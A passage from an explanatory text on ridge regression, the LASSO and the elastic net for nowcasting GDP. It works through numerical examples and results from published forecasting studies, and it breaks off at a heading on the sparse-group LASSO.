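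Accurate coefficient estimates become valuable when the correlations among indicators change. If the correlation in the example falls from 0.95 to 0.5 in the new quarter, the excess error of OLS rises to 0.179, compared with 0.057 for ridge at λ = 0.05 and 0.038 at λ = 0.5. Heavy shrinkage has the lowest error here because the two true coefficients are close to each other, so a forecast that relies on the sum alone loses little accuracy.

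The lecture notes *Kernel machines* prove a stronger theorem that covers such cases. Any positive λ below 2σ²/(TΣb²) makes ridge more accurate than OLS for every weighted sum of the coefficients. A forecast is such a sum, with the new values of the indicators as weights, so the guarantee still holds if the way the indicators move together changes, but not if the true coefficients change. In the example, the guarantee covers penalties up to 0.098.

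### Effective degrees of freedom

A ridge regression on 100 predictors has 100 coefficients, but they are not free to fit the data as OLS coefficients are. The effective degrees of freedom measure how much freedom remains:

df(λ) = Σᵢ dᵢ/(dᵢ + λ)

For OLS, the effective degrees of freedom equal p, the number of predictors. In the two-predictor example, ridge reduces them from 2 to 1.48 at λ = 0.05 and to 0.89 at λ = 0.5.

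The reduction is much larger in a panel whose indicators move together with the business cycle. Consider 100 standardised indicators observed for 300 quarters, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The first component has a variance of 50.5, and the other 99 have a variance of 0.5 each. At λ = 4 the multipliers are 0.93 for the first component and 0.11 for the rest, so the regression has about 12 effective degrees of freedom.

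Suppose also that the common component carries all the predictable variation in growth, and that this variation is as large as the noise. The excess forecast error is then 0.333σ² for OLS and 0.012σ² for ridge. A regression on the first component alone would reduce the error to 0.003σ², but the forecaster would have to know that one component is enough.

### The penalty as a prior belief

Ridge also has a Bayesian reading. If the forecaster believes before seeing the data that each coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and if the noise is normal, then the ridge coefficients are the mean of the updated belief. Breheny states the theorem with a penalty of σ²/τ² on the undivided RSS, which corresponds to

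λ = σ²/(Tτ²)

Noisier growth calls for a larger penalty. A longer history or an expectation of larger coefficients calls for a smaller one.

The size of the panel matters too. With p standardised predictors, this belief implies an expected predictable variance of pτ², whatever the correlations among them. Someone who expects the whole panel to explain a variance of S should therefore set τ² = S/p, and

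λ = pσ²/(TS)

The penalty λ has to rise in proportion to the number of predictors. A forecaster who doubles the number of predictors but keeps the same λ is in effect assuming that growth has become more predictable.

Intervals around the forecast are harder to obtain. Gao and Tsay note that the bias in the coefficients, λ(X′X/T + λI)⁻¹b, depends on the unknown coefficients b. To correct for it, they substitute the ridge estimates for b, subtract the estimated bias, and repeat. When there are fewer predictors than quarters, the corrected estimates converge to OLS, which removes the bias but brings back the estimation variance.

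### Ridge forecasts and factor forecasts

A regression on the first few principal components multiplies the OLS coefficients by 1 for the components it keeps and by 0 for the others. Ridge uses multipliers that fall gradually as the component variances get smaller. When a few components have very large variances and the rest have small ones, as in a panel of business cycle indicators, the two methods have similar multipliers and produce similar forecasts.

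In *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008) tested ridge regression on 131 monthly US series from 1959 to 2003. They forecast industrial production and consumer price inflation 12 months ahead, a longer horizon than in nowcasting. Each regression used the latest ten years of data, so there were more predictors than months. They set the ridge penalty so that the regression left a chosen share of the target's variance unexplained in the 1960s, then kept the penalty fixed. They also ran the LASSO, which penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero, and adjusted its penalty to keep a chosen number of predictors.

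The table gives mean squared errors relative to a random walk for one intermediate setting of each method.

| | Principal components (10) | Ridge (half of variance unexplained) | LASSO (10 predictors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 1971–2002 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1971–1984 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 1985–2002 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Inflation, 1971–2002 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 1971–1984 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
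| 1985–2002 | 1.71 | 1.11 | 1.14 |

No method is clearly best over the whole period. With three components instead of ten, the principal component forecast of inflation would have scored 0.55. All the gain over the random walk comes from the years before 1985. Afterwards, all three methods did worse than the random walk at these settings, ridge by the smallest margin.

At this setting, the ridge forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 with the ten-component forecasts for industrial production and 0.92 for inflation. The correlations were 0.62 and 0.68 with the lightest penalty, and 0.48 and 0.33 with the heaviest. Ridge thus resembled the factor forecast most closely at about the penalties where it forecast best, which supports the view that both methods use the same common movements.

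Ridge forecasts were also not very sensitive to the choice of λ. They were good for penalties on the undivided RSS between half and ten times the number of predictors. By the formula for λ above, that range corresponds to a prior belief that the panel explains from about 67 percent down to 9 percent of the target's variance.

The LASSO result is more surprising, because a regression on ten series forecast about as well as methods that use all 131. For industrial production, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the ten-component forecasts. (The published table repeats the same row of correlations for inflation, possibly by mistake.) De Mol and colleagues attribute the result to collinearity. If most series follow the same few factors, a few well-chosen series can represent the rest. But many different small sets would do equally well, and the LASSO selected different series at the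 start and end of the test period, although they generally belonged to the same economic categories. Its selections are therefore poor evidence about which indicators drive the economy.

De Mol and colleagues also proved that ridge forecasts converge to the best possible forecast as the numbers of series and months both grow, even if the series far outnumber the months. The proof assumes that a few factors drive both the target and a large part of the panel. The variances of the factor components then grow in proportion to the number of series, so the penalty can grow almost as fast and suppress the components that contain only noise without distorting the factor components. The guaranteed rate of convergence is slower than the known rate for principal components, which requires stricter assumptions.

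### A signal in a low-variance component

Ridge shrinks the principal components of the indicators more when their variance is lower, regardless of how well they predict growth. If growth depends on a combination of indicators that varies little, ridge heavily shrinks that combination even though the forecaster needs it. De Mol and colleagues point out that principal component regression has the same weakness.

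Suppose that one of the 99 small components in the panel of 100 indicators described above carries all the signal, instead of the common component. At λ = 4, the excess error of ridge then rises from 0.012σ² to 0.80σ², compared with 0.333σ² for OLS. The best penalty for this case, about 0.17, lowers it only to 0.25σ².

Long and short interest rates, for example, tend to move together, so the gap between them is a low-variance combination, yet economists have long used it to predict recessions. A simple remedy is to add the gap to the panel as its own column. Standardisation then gives it the same variance as any other indicator, and ridge no longer needs two large, opposite coefficients to capture it. Replacing one of the two rates with the gap would not change OLS forecasts, but ridge forecasts depend on how the forecaster defines the columns.

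### A panel padded with irrelevant series

Ridge never sets a coefficient to exactly zero, so every irrelevant series adds some noise to the forecast. Suppose five uncorrelated indicators together carry a signal as large as the noise, and the forecaster has 300 quarters of data. With the best λ, ridge on those five has an excess error of 0.016σ². Now add 95 irrelevant series, uncorrelated with the five and with each other. All 100 series have the same variance, so ridge has to shrink the useful coefficients as much as the useless ones. The best λ now multiplies every OLS coefficient by 0.75, and the excess error is 0.25σ², about 15 times as high. OLS on all 100 would have an excess error of 0.333σ², so ridge still improves on it, but by much less than dropping the irrelevant series would.

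Internet searches are an extreme case of such a panel. In *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, Ferrara and Simoni (2020) used weekly indexes of Google search volume in 296 categories per country, from 2004 to 2018, to nowcast GDP growth in the euro area, the United States and Germany. For the euro area, they pooled the categories of six countries, which gave them 1,776 series for at most a few dozen quarters.

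Their method first discards most of the search series. For each category, they regress GDP growth on a business or sentiment survey, industrial production and that one search series. They keep the series only if its t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) is large enough in absolute value, which tests whether the searches add anything to the official data. They then apply ridge to the survey, industrial production and the remaining search series, choosing λ by generalised cross-validation, a shortcut for estimating out-of-sample error.

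Ferrara and Simoni recommend strict thresholds for preselection. The strictest is a t-statistic of about 2.6, which roughly 1 percent of irrelevant series would pass by chance. For the euro area, that is about 18 series, so the regression still needs a penalty after preselection. They proved that in large samples preselection almost certainly keeps all the relevant search series, provided that each is sufficiently correlated with growth after accounting for the official data. A series that matters only in combination with others can fail the test.

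Their simulations show that adding mostly irrelevant series makes forecasts worse, and that a strict threshold limits the damage. With 100 observations and 150 candidate series, adding 50 more, of which only five were relevant, raised the forecast error by 12 to 15 percent with the loosest threshold and by 1 to 5 percent with the strictest.

### When in the quarter searches help

Ferrara and Simoni estimated a separate model for each of the 13 weeks of a quarter. For the euro area, the first survey arrives in week 5, the second in week 9, industrial production in week 11 and the third survey in week 13. The table gives RMSFEs for euro-area growth in percentage points.

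| Period and model | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 9 | Week 11 | Week 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 Q1–2016 Q1: ridge, all searches | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Ridge after preselection | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Official data only | none yet | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2017 Q1–2018 Q4: ridge, all searches | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Ridge after preselection | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
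| Official data only | none yet | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Preselection lowered the error in every week shown, often by half. Without preselection, ridge regression on the full set of searches did worse throughout 2014–2016 than a model using only two official indicators, as the padding argument predicts.

The searches are most clearly useful in the first four weeks, when the forecaster has no official figures for the quarter. In the calm years 2014 to 2016, preselected searches gave errors of 0.24 to 0.29 points in those weeks, not far above the 0.21 reached in the last week. Once a survey was available, the searches added little, and from week 11 nowcasts using official data were slightly more accurate without them. In 2017 and 2018, when growth slowed unexpectedly, the searches improved the nowcast in every week and more than halved the error at the end of the quarter.

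Results elsewhere also varied. In Germany, the searches reduced the error in both periods. In the United States in 2014–2016, they made almost no difference in weeks 5 and 13, but in 2017–2018 they cut the week 13 error from 0.30 to 0.13. A test with true data vintages for the euro area in 2014–2016 supported the main findings. But each period has only eight or nine quarters, so one or two nowcasts could account for much of a difference in error.

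The euro area results for the recession of 2008 and 2009 instead favour using all the searches without preselection. In week 5, ridge on all the searches and no official data had an RMSFE of 0.77 points, against 1.56 for the preselected model and 1.53 for official data alone. Ferrara and Simoni conclude that forecasters need not preselect in a recession and that searches are then more informative than official data. The US results fit this conclusion less well, because official data alone had an RMSFE of 0.84 in week 5 and 0.78 in week 13, against 0.97 and 1.22 for searches alone. The recession test also covers only six quarters, and its first nowcast relied on at most 11 quarters of earlier data. With so few observations, t-statistics are a very unreliable way to choose which of 1,776 series to keep.

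## LASSO and the selection of indicators

Ridge regression keeps every series in the panel, so Ferrara and Simoni had to discard most of their search series with separate tests before they ran it. The LASSO selects predictors and estimates their coefficients in one step. It minimises

RSS/T + 2λ Σ|b|

LASSO penalises the absolute size of each coefficient instead of its square. As with ridge, the predictors are standardised and growth is measured as a deviation from its mean.

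### Why some coefficients are exactly zero

Minimising this sum is equivalent to minimising the RSS under a limit on Σ|b|, with a tighter limit for a larger λ. With two predictors, the pairs of coefficients within the limit form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. Pairs with the same RSS form ellipses around the OLS estimate. The LASSO solution is the point where an expanding ellipse first touches the diamond, often at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. Ridge limits the sum of squares, so its permitted pairs form a circle, which an ellipse touches on an axis only by coincidence.

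Raising a coefficient from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.0001λ to the ridge penalty but 0.02λ to the LASSO penalty. A predictor only weakly related to growth does not improve the fit enough to offset the LASSO penalty, so its coefficient stays at zero.

If the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample, the problem splits into a separate one for each coefficient, which is to choose the b that minimises

(b − b̂)² + 2λ|b|

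where b̂ is the OLS estimate. For positive b the derivative is 2(b − b̂) + 2λ, which is zero at b = b̂ − λ. If b̂ lies between 0 and λ, the derivative is positive for every positive b, so the best choice is zero. Negative estimates work the same way, which gives

LASSO coefficient = sign(b̂) · max(|b̂| − λ, 0)

Statisticians call this rule soft-thresholding. The table shows its results for λ = 0.1 and those of ridge, which divides each coefficient by 1.1 at the same λ.

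| OLS | LASSO | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.07 |
| −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.27 |

### When dropping a predictor pays

Suppose there are T = 100 quarters of data, the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 1, and one predictor has a true coefficient of 0.05. Omitting the predictor adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected squared forecast error. Estimating its coefficient by OLS adds σ²/T = 0.01, four times as much. Omitting the predictor is better whenever its true coefficient is smaller than σ/√T, which is 0.1 here.

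The forecaster doesn't know the true coefficient, so the LASSO must use the noisy estimate. With λ = 0.1, it sets this coefficient to zero in 62 percent of samples. Its average squared error is 0.0031, still less than a third of the OLS error.

These reductions in error accumulate in a panel with many irrelevant series. In the earlier panel of five useful indicators and 95 irrelevant ones, the best ridge regression had an excess error of 0.25σ², while the LASSO with its best λ, about 0.08σ, has an excess error of 0.068σ². This advantage depends on the signal being concentrated in a few series. If all 100 series had equal coefficients and the same total signal, ridge would still have an excess error of 0.25σ², but the LASSO's would be 0.32σ², only slightly below the 0.333σ² of OLS.

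### Coordinate descent and the solution path

A more direct way to select predictors would be to try every subset of a given size and keep the one that fits best. Wang, Zhu and Yu (2020), in *Variable Selection in Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors*, point out that this is infeasible in a large panel. There are about 4 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose ten predictors from 420. The LASSO replaces that search with a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one.

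When the predictors are correlated, the best coefficient for one depends on the coefficients of the others. Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007), in *Pathwise coordinate optimization*, recommend coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time. For each predictor, the algorithm subtracts the current contribution of all the other predictors from growth, regresses the remainder on that predictor, and soft-thresholds the resulting coefficient by λ. It cycles through the predictors until the coefficients stop changing.

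Suppose two indicators have a correlation of 0.95, their covariances with growth are 0.49 and 0.46, and λ = 0.1. Starting from zero, the first coefficient becomes 0.49 − 0.1 = 0.39. The first indicator then accounts for 0.95 × 0.39 = 0.37 of the second one's covariance with growth. The remaining 0.09 is below λ, so the second coefficient stays at zero, and another cycle changes nothing. If the algorithm had started with the second indicator, it would have reached the same solution after more cycles. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge because the penalty is a sum of separate terms, one for each coefficient.

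Forecasters usually compare solutions for many values of λ, which together form a path. The path starts with λ equal to the largest absolute covariance between any predictor and growth, where all coefficients are zero. The algorithm then lowers λ in small steps and starts each problem from the previous solution, which is close to the new one. In the three-coefficient example, the first predictor enters when λ falls below 0.50, the third at 0.30 and the second at 0.08. With correlated predictors, a coefficient can also return to zero as λ falls. *Data-driven configuration tuning of glmnet for balancing accuracy and computational efficiency* (2026) describes how glmnet, a widely used R package, solves the problem on a grid of λ values and fills in the rest of the path by linear interpolation.

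At every LASSO solution, each selected predictor has an absolute covariance of λ with the residuals, and no omitted predictor has a larger one. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, uses this condition to show that a unique solution has at most as many nonzero coefficients as observations. The selected columns must be linearly independent, and T rows allow at most T independent columns. On Marcellino and Schumacher's 59 quarters of German data, the LASSO could therefore keep at most 59 of the 111 indicators, even before adding lags.

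The LASSO solution is unique with probability one if the predictors have a continuous distribution. It may not be unique if, for example, the panel contains the same series twice, because any split of the coefficient between the two copies gives the same fit and the same penalty. In an example with five observations and ten predictors, Tibshirani obtained a solution with three predictors from one algorithm and a solution with four from another. All solutions at a given λ have the same fitted values for past data, and no two of them give a predictor opposite signs. Their forecasts can still differ if an exact relation among the predictors no longer holds in the new quarter.

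### Near-substitutes

The two indicators with a correlation of 0.95 were almost equally good, yet the LASSO dropped one of them. If they are truly equally good and growth has a variance of 1, the difference between their covariances with growth has a standard error of about 0.03 in a sample of 100 quarters, so another sample could easily swap the two covariances. The LASSO would then drop the first indicator and give the second a coefficient of 0.39. Ridge at the same λ would keep both, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.13 in one sample and the reverse in the other.

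The forecasts change far less than the selection. The two samples give forecasts of 0.39x₁ and 0.39x₂, which have a correlation of 0.95. This fits De Mol and colleagues' finding that LASSO forecasts were about as accurate as those from factor methods, even though the selected series changed over time.

### The irrepresentable condition

A longer history does not always solve the selection problem. Suppose growth equals x₁ + x₂ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated. A third indicator, x₃, has no effect of its own but is correlated at 0.6 with each of them, as a composite index might be with two of its sectors. Its covariance with growth is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while the covariance of x₁ and of x₂ with growth is 1.

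The LASSO therefore selects the irrelevant indicator first. Even with unlimited data, it selects only x₃ for λ between 0.7 and 1.2 and all three indicators for any smaller λ, so no value of λ makes it select exactly x₁ and x₂.

The irrepresentable condition rules out such cases. Regress an irrelevant predictor on all the relevant ones, and let π(k) be its coefficient on relevant predictor k. The condition requires

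|Σ π(k) · sign(b(k))| < 1

for every irrelevant predictor. In the example the sum is 1.2. Uematsu and Tanaka (2017), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Variable Selection with a Very Large Number of Predictors*, explain that the LASSO needs this condition to recover the correct signs of all coefficients, zeros included, as the sample grows. Proofs that it selects the right predictors usually need a stronger version, which sums the absolute values of π(k) and requires the total to stay below some constant less than 1.

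Uematsu and Tanaka think it unrealistic to expect macroeconomic data to satisfy the stronger version. Macroeconomic series are correlated, so regressing an irrelevant series on the relevant ones will usually give several sizeable coefficients, and the sum tends to grow with the number of relevant series. Lags make the problem worse, because relevant and irrelevant columns may come from the same series. If April's industrial production matters and March's does not, the March column can still be a close substitute for the April one. Uematsu and Tanaka warn that a violation would undermine any economic interpretation of the selected coefficients.

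When the forecaster chooses λ for accuracy, LASSO selects some irrelevant predictors even if the predictors are uncorrelated. In the panel with 95 irrelevant series, LASSO keeps about 15 of them at the λ that gives the best forecasts, because a penalty strict enough to exclude them all would shrink the five useful coefficients too much. In simulations by Wang and colleagues where very few predictors mattered, the adaptive LASSO, a variant with unequal penalties, also selected many spurious variables. Simple forward selection, which adds the most helpful remaining predictor at each step, did better.

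### Good forecasts from the wrong predictors

In the example with x₃, the LASSO at λ = 0.1 gives coefficients of 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07 with unlimited data. It wrongly selects x₃, which is irrelevant, but the squared bias of the forecast is only 0.02, compared with a predictable variance of 2. The coefficient on x₃ makes up for part of the shrinkage in the other two.

Theory gives a more general guarantee. Let s be the number of predictors with nonzero coefficients. With a suitable λ, the average squared gap between the fitted values and the truly predictable part of growth is, with high probability, at most a constant times

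σ² · s · log(p) / T

OLS on the correct s predictors would have an error of σ²s/T, so the log(p) factor in the LASSO's error comes from not knowing which predictors are relevant. It arises because λ has to exceed the chance covariances between the p predictors and the noise, and the largest of these grows roughly with √(log(p)/T). Increasing the number of predictors from 420 to 4,200 raises log(p) by only 38 percent.

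The standard version of this result assumes independent normal errors, fixed predictors and a small s. It also requires that no small group of predictors is nearly collinear, a weaker condition than the irrepresentable condition. The bound is more useful for judging how the error grows than how large it is, since the constant multiplying sλ² in Uematsu and Tanaka's version is at least 40 for standardised predictors.

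Macroeconomic data are neither independent nor fixed. For stationary Gaussian series that are correlated over time and with each other, Uematsu and Tanaka derive a bound on the root of the squared error that is larger by a factor of log(pT). Babii and colleagues allow heavy tails as well, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. Their squared error is of the order of the larger of

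s · p^(2/κ) / T^(2 − 2/κ)  and  s · log(p) / T

Heavier tails or more persistence in the data lower κ. If dependence between quarters fades geometrically, and the predictors and errors have finite moments up to the sixth, κ is about 3. A tenfold increase in the number of predictors then multiplies the first term by 4.6. With lighter tails, the second term dominates.

Their result requires the predictors to have slightly more than four finite moments. It assumes approximate rather than exact sparsity, so many coefficients can be small but nonzero as long as a few predictors capture most of the signal. Like the simpler bounds, it also assumes stable coefficients, so it does not apply if the relation between the indicators and growth changes.

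### Bias on large coefficients

Soft-thresholding subtracts the same λ from every coefficient it keeps, however strong the evidence for it. Three common variants reduce this bias.

The adaptive LASSO gives each coefficient its own penalty, λ/|b̃|^γ, where b̃ is a preliminary estimate from OLS or ridge and γ is a positive number. Predictors with larger preliminary estimates, in absolute value, get a lighter penalty. The relaxed LASSO selects predictors with λ, then runs a second LASSO on the selected ones with a smaller penalty, φλ, where φ lies between 0 and 1. As φ approaches zero, the relaxed LASSO approaches post-LASSO, which uses OLS in the second step.

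The table continues the earlier example with uncorrelated predictors. The adaptive LASSO uses the OLS estimates as b̃, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.02. The others use λ = 0.1, and the relaxed LASSO also uses φ = 0.5.

| OLS | LASSO | Adaptive | Relaxed | Post-LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Removing the bias increases the expected squared error when coefficients are weak. The next table gives this error from one coefficient with 100 quarters, σ = 1 and λ = 0.1.

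| True coefficient | OLS | LASSO | Post-LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0015 | 0.0080 |
| 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0031 | 0.0090 |
| 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |

Shrinkage doubles the LASSO's error for the strong coefficient, and post-LASSO removes this increase. For the two weak coefficients, however, post-LASSO loses most of the LASSO's gain over OLS. This is because a weak coefficient passes the threshold mainly when noise has inflated its estimate, and re-estimating it by OLS restores the inflated value.

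Post-LASSO therefore works best with a stricter λ and a few strong predictors, as in Wasserbacher and Spindler's simulation. In the panel with five useful and 95 irrelevant series, its lowest excess error is 0.017σ², about the same as that of OLS on the five useful series.

Some of these variants have the oracle property, which means that in large samples they select the right predictors and estimate their coefficients as precisely as if the forecaster had known the right predictors in advance. Uematsu and Tanaka prove this for two related penalties, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) and MCP (minimax concave penalty), which stop rising once a coefficient is large. The proof requires every nonzero coefficient to be large relative to the noise, a condition they concede seems stringent in economics.

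### LASSO and post-LASSO on US GDP

Uematsu and Tanaka compared these methods in nowcasts of US GDP growth. They used 117 monthly series with eight lags, which gave 1,045 coefficients for at most 227 quarters of data. The table shows mean squared errors relative to an autoregression with four lags, by how many months of the quarter's data were available.

| Period and method | One month | Two months | Three months |
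|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2016: LASSO | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| MCP | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Post-LASSO | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 2000–2007: LASSO | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Post-LASSO | 1.51 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| 2008–2016: LASSO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Post-LASSO | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Post-LASSO was less accurate than the LASSO in almost every case, and before 2008 it was worse than the autoregression. Uematsu and Tanaka suggest that the first step left too many predictors for OLS to estimate well. MCP, which also reduces the bias on large coefficients but has no OLS step, was somewhat more accurate than the LASSO with one or two months of data.

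These figures do not account for publication delays. Imposing the delays of August 2016 on every quarter and filling the gaps by interpolation raised the LASSO's ratios by only about 0.01. A dynamic factor model did better than the LASSO with two or three months of data (0.49 and 0.47, against 0.57 in both cases) but worse with one month (0.66 against 0.61).

### The components of GDP

Jokubaitis, Celov and Leipus (2019), in *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components*, tested more of the variants. They nowcast investment, private consumption, exports and imports from up to 2,400 monthly series averaged to quarterly frequency. The test covered 2005 to early 2019, and they made each nowcast in the last month of the quarter.

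They also proposed combining the LASSO with principal components. This method uses the LASSO to select series, computes the principal components of those series, and runs a second LASSO on the components. If the selected series are noisy measures of the same few movements, the second LASSO can estimate the effects of those movements instead of dividing them among similar series.

The table shows RMSFEs for US investment, which they considered the hardest component to predict.

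| Method | Expanding window | 13-year rolling window | Expanding window, 2015–2019 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 1.09 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| Relaxed LASSO | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 1.18 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| LASSO on principal components | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Factor model, all series | 1.18 | 1.47 | 1.14 |
| Factor model, LASSO-selected series | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Autoregressive moving average (ARMA) | 1.48 | 1.49 | 0.99 |

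Relaxing the penalty improved the nowcast by about 6 percent with an expanding window and hardly at all with a rolling one. The gain came from the earlier years, especially the financial crisis, when the RMSFE was 1.44 for the relaxed LASSO and 1.72 for the ordinary one. From 2015 on, the ordinary LASSO was more accurate. The adaptive LASSO typically selected 55 variables, about twice as many as the relaxed version, and Jokubaitis and colleagues think the extra variables added noise.

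Principal components helped more consistently. With the number of selected series fixed, the relaxed LASSO's error rose from 1.06 with ten series to 1.18 with 30, while the version with principal components rose from 1.00 to 1.08. The differences between the two were not statistically significant for nowcasts, however. OLS on the first five components of the selected series also had an error of 1.01, so most of the improvement probably comes from the components rather than the second penalty.

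The LASSO often selected housing and construction series, such as building permits and construction employment, which are obviously linked to investment. It selected other series only before or only after the crisis. Jokubaitis and colleagues interpret this as a possible structural break, but the LASSO could also produce this pattern by switching between series that carry nearly the same information.

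The evidence for the variants is weaker for the same four components in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Among 19 models, the LASSO on principal components had the best median rank for nowcasts, at 5.5. The adaptive LASSO had a median rank of 7.5, the ordinary LASSO 8 and the relaxed LASSO 10, although the relaxed LASSO had outperformed the ordinary one for US investment.

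## Elastic net and penalties that group related lags

When several indicators carry nearly the same information, the LASSO tends to keep one and drop the rest. The forecast then depends on every revision and measurement error in that one series. The elastic net spreads the weight by adding ridge's penalty to the LASSO's. It minimises

RSS/T + 2λ₁ Σ|b| + λ₂ Σb²

Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie proposed the elastic net in 2005. It combines the LASSO penalty, weighted by λ₁, with the ridge penalty, weighted by λ₂. Setting λ₂ to zero gives the LASSO, and setting λ₁ to zero gives ridge. The R package glmnet instead takes one overall penalty λ and a mixing parameter α, with λ₁ = αλ and λ₂ = (1 − α)λ.

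### Two identical indicators

Suppose two standardised indicators have been identical in every past quarter, and their combined OLS coefficient is 0.8. The data determine only s, the sum of the two coefficients. With non-negative coefficients, the LASSO at λ = 0.1 minimises (s − 0.8)² + 0.2s, so s = 0.7. Any non-negative split of 0.7 between them has the same penalty.

For a given sum of the two coefficients, the ridge penalty is smallest when they are equal. If both equal b, ridge at λ = 0.1 minimises (2b − 0.8)² + 0.2b², which gives b = 0.381. The elastic net with both penalties at 0.1 adds 0.4b to this expression, which lowers b to 0.333.

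| Method | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | undetermined | undetermined | 0.8 |
| LASSO, λ = 0.1 | between 0 and 0.7 | the remainder | 0.7 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.762 |
| Elastic net, λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The split makes no difference to the forecast as long as the indicators stay identical. But suppose that in the new quarter each indicator contains an independent measurement error with variance v. These errors add 0.49v to the variance of the forecast if the LASSO has put all its weight on one indicator, but only 0.22v with the elastic net's equal weights.

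### The grouping effect

Zou and Hastie called the tendency to give similar predictors similar coefficients the grouping effect. For two predictors with correlation ρ, both with positive coefficients, the elastic net solution satisfies

b₁ − b₂ = (c₁ − c₂) / (1 − ρ + λ₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the predictors' covariances with growth. In the earlier example of two indicators with a correlation of 0.95, these covariances were 0.49 and 0.46. Without the ridge term, the coefficients would have to differ by 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. The LASSO at 0.1 allows a sum of only about 0.39, so it drops the second indicator. Adding λ₂ = 0.1 reduces the gap to 0.2, and the elastic net keeps both indicators, with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.08. At λ₂ = 0.5 they are 0.18 and 0.13.

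With more than two predictors, a similar argument shows that two selected coefficients with the same sign differ by at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂ times the standard deviation of growth. This limit is zero for identical predictors but loose for moderately correlated ones.

The ridge term also removes two technical limits of the LASSO. The elastic net is equivalent to a LASSO regression on a dataset with one artificial row added per predictor, just as ridge is equivalent to least squares on such a dataset. The added rows allow the elastic net to select more predictors than there are quarters. They also make the solution unique, even if the panel contains the same series twice.

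### Shrinking twice

The elastic net shrinks each coefficient it keeps in two ways. For uncorrelated predictors, the solution is

b = sign(b̂) · max(|b̂| − λ₁, 0) / (1 + λ₂)

With both penalties at 0.1, the lasso penalty reduces an OLS coefficient of 0.50 to 0.40, and the ridge penalty then reduces it to 0.36. Zou and Hastie considered the second reduction unnecessary bias. They called this solution the naive elastic net and multiplied its coefficients by 1 + λ₂, which restores the coefficient to 0.40. Some software, including glmnet, omits this correction.

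The correction is exact only for uncorrelated predictors. For the two identical indicators, it raises each coefficient from 0.333 to 0.367 and their sum to 0.733, above the LASSO's 0.7. The correction adds back 10 percent, but the ridge term had shrunk the sum by only about 5 percent because the common movement of two identical indicators has a high variance.

### Why lags need more structure

The elastic net does not use the fact that 12 of the 420 columns in a nowcasting regression are successive months of the same series. Its grouping effect depends on the correlation between columns, and monthly growth rates can be noisy and only weakly related from one month to the next, so it will often fail to link these months. Raising λ₂ from 0 to 0.1 reduces the gap between two coefficients by two thirds when their columns have a correlation of 0.95, but by only a ninth when the correlation is 0.2.

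Separate penalties on each lag can also remove an indicator whose effect is spread over many months. Suppose 12 monthly lags are standardised and uncorrelated, and each has a coefficient of 0.08. The LASSO at λ = 0.1 sets all 12 to zero, even though together they explain a variance of 0.077. If the forecaster first sums the lags into one column and standardises it, the coefficient is 0.08 × √12 = 0.28, and the LASSO shrinks it to 0.18.

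A simple sum weights all lags equally, which is often wrong, as the 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 pattern of quarterly growth shows. A better method would let the weights vary across lags, but not independently of one another.

### Polynomial lag weights

Babii and colleagues build the weights from Legendre polynomials. Let u = j/12 be the position of monthly lag j, so that u is 0 for the latest month and 11/12 for the oldest. The first four polynomials on this scale are

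w₀ = 1

w₁ = 2u − 1

w₂ = 6u² − 6u + 1

w₃ = 20u³ − 30u² + 12u − 1

The coefficient on lag j is then

b(j) = [β₀w₀(u) + β₁w₁(u) + β₂w₂(u) + β₃w₃(u)] / 12

Four parameters replace 12 free coefficients. If β₀ = 1, β₁ = −1 and the other two are zero, the weights decline in a straight line from 0.167 for the latest month to 0.014 for the oldest. The third and fourth terms add curvature, so the weights can also peak in the middle or change sign.

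Legendre weights are linear in the parameters, unlike the exponential weights of standard MIDAS, so the forecaster can calculate four columns for each indicator in advance. Column l is the sum of the 12 monthly values, each multiplied by wₗ(u)/12. Any penalised regression can then use these columns in place of the monthly lags, and the problem remains convex.

Simple powers of u could produce the same curves, but their columns would be highly collinear. If the monthly values are uncorrelated, the columns built from u and u² have a correlation of 0.97. Those built from Legendre polynomials are nearly uncorrelated, which makes them easier to penalize separately.

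### The sparse-group LASSO

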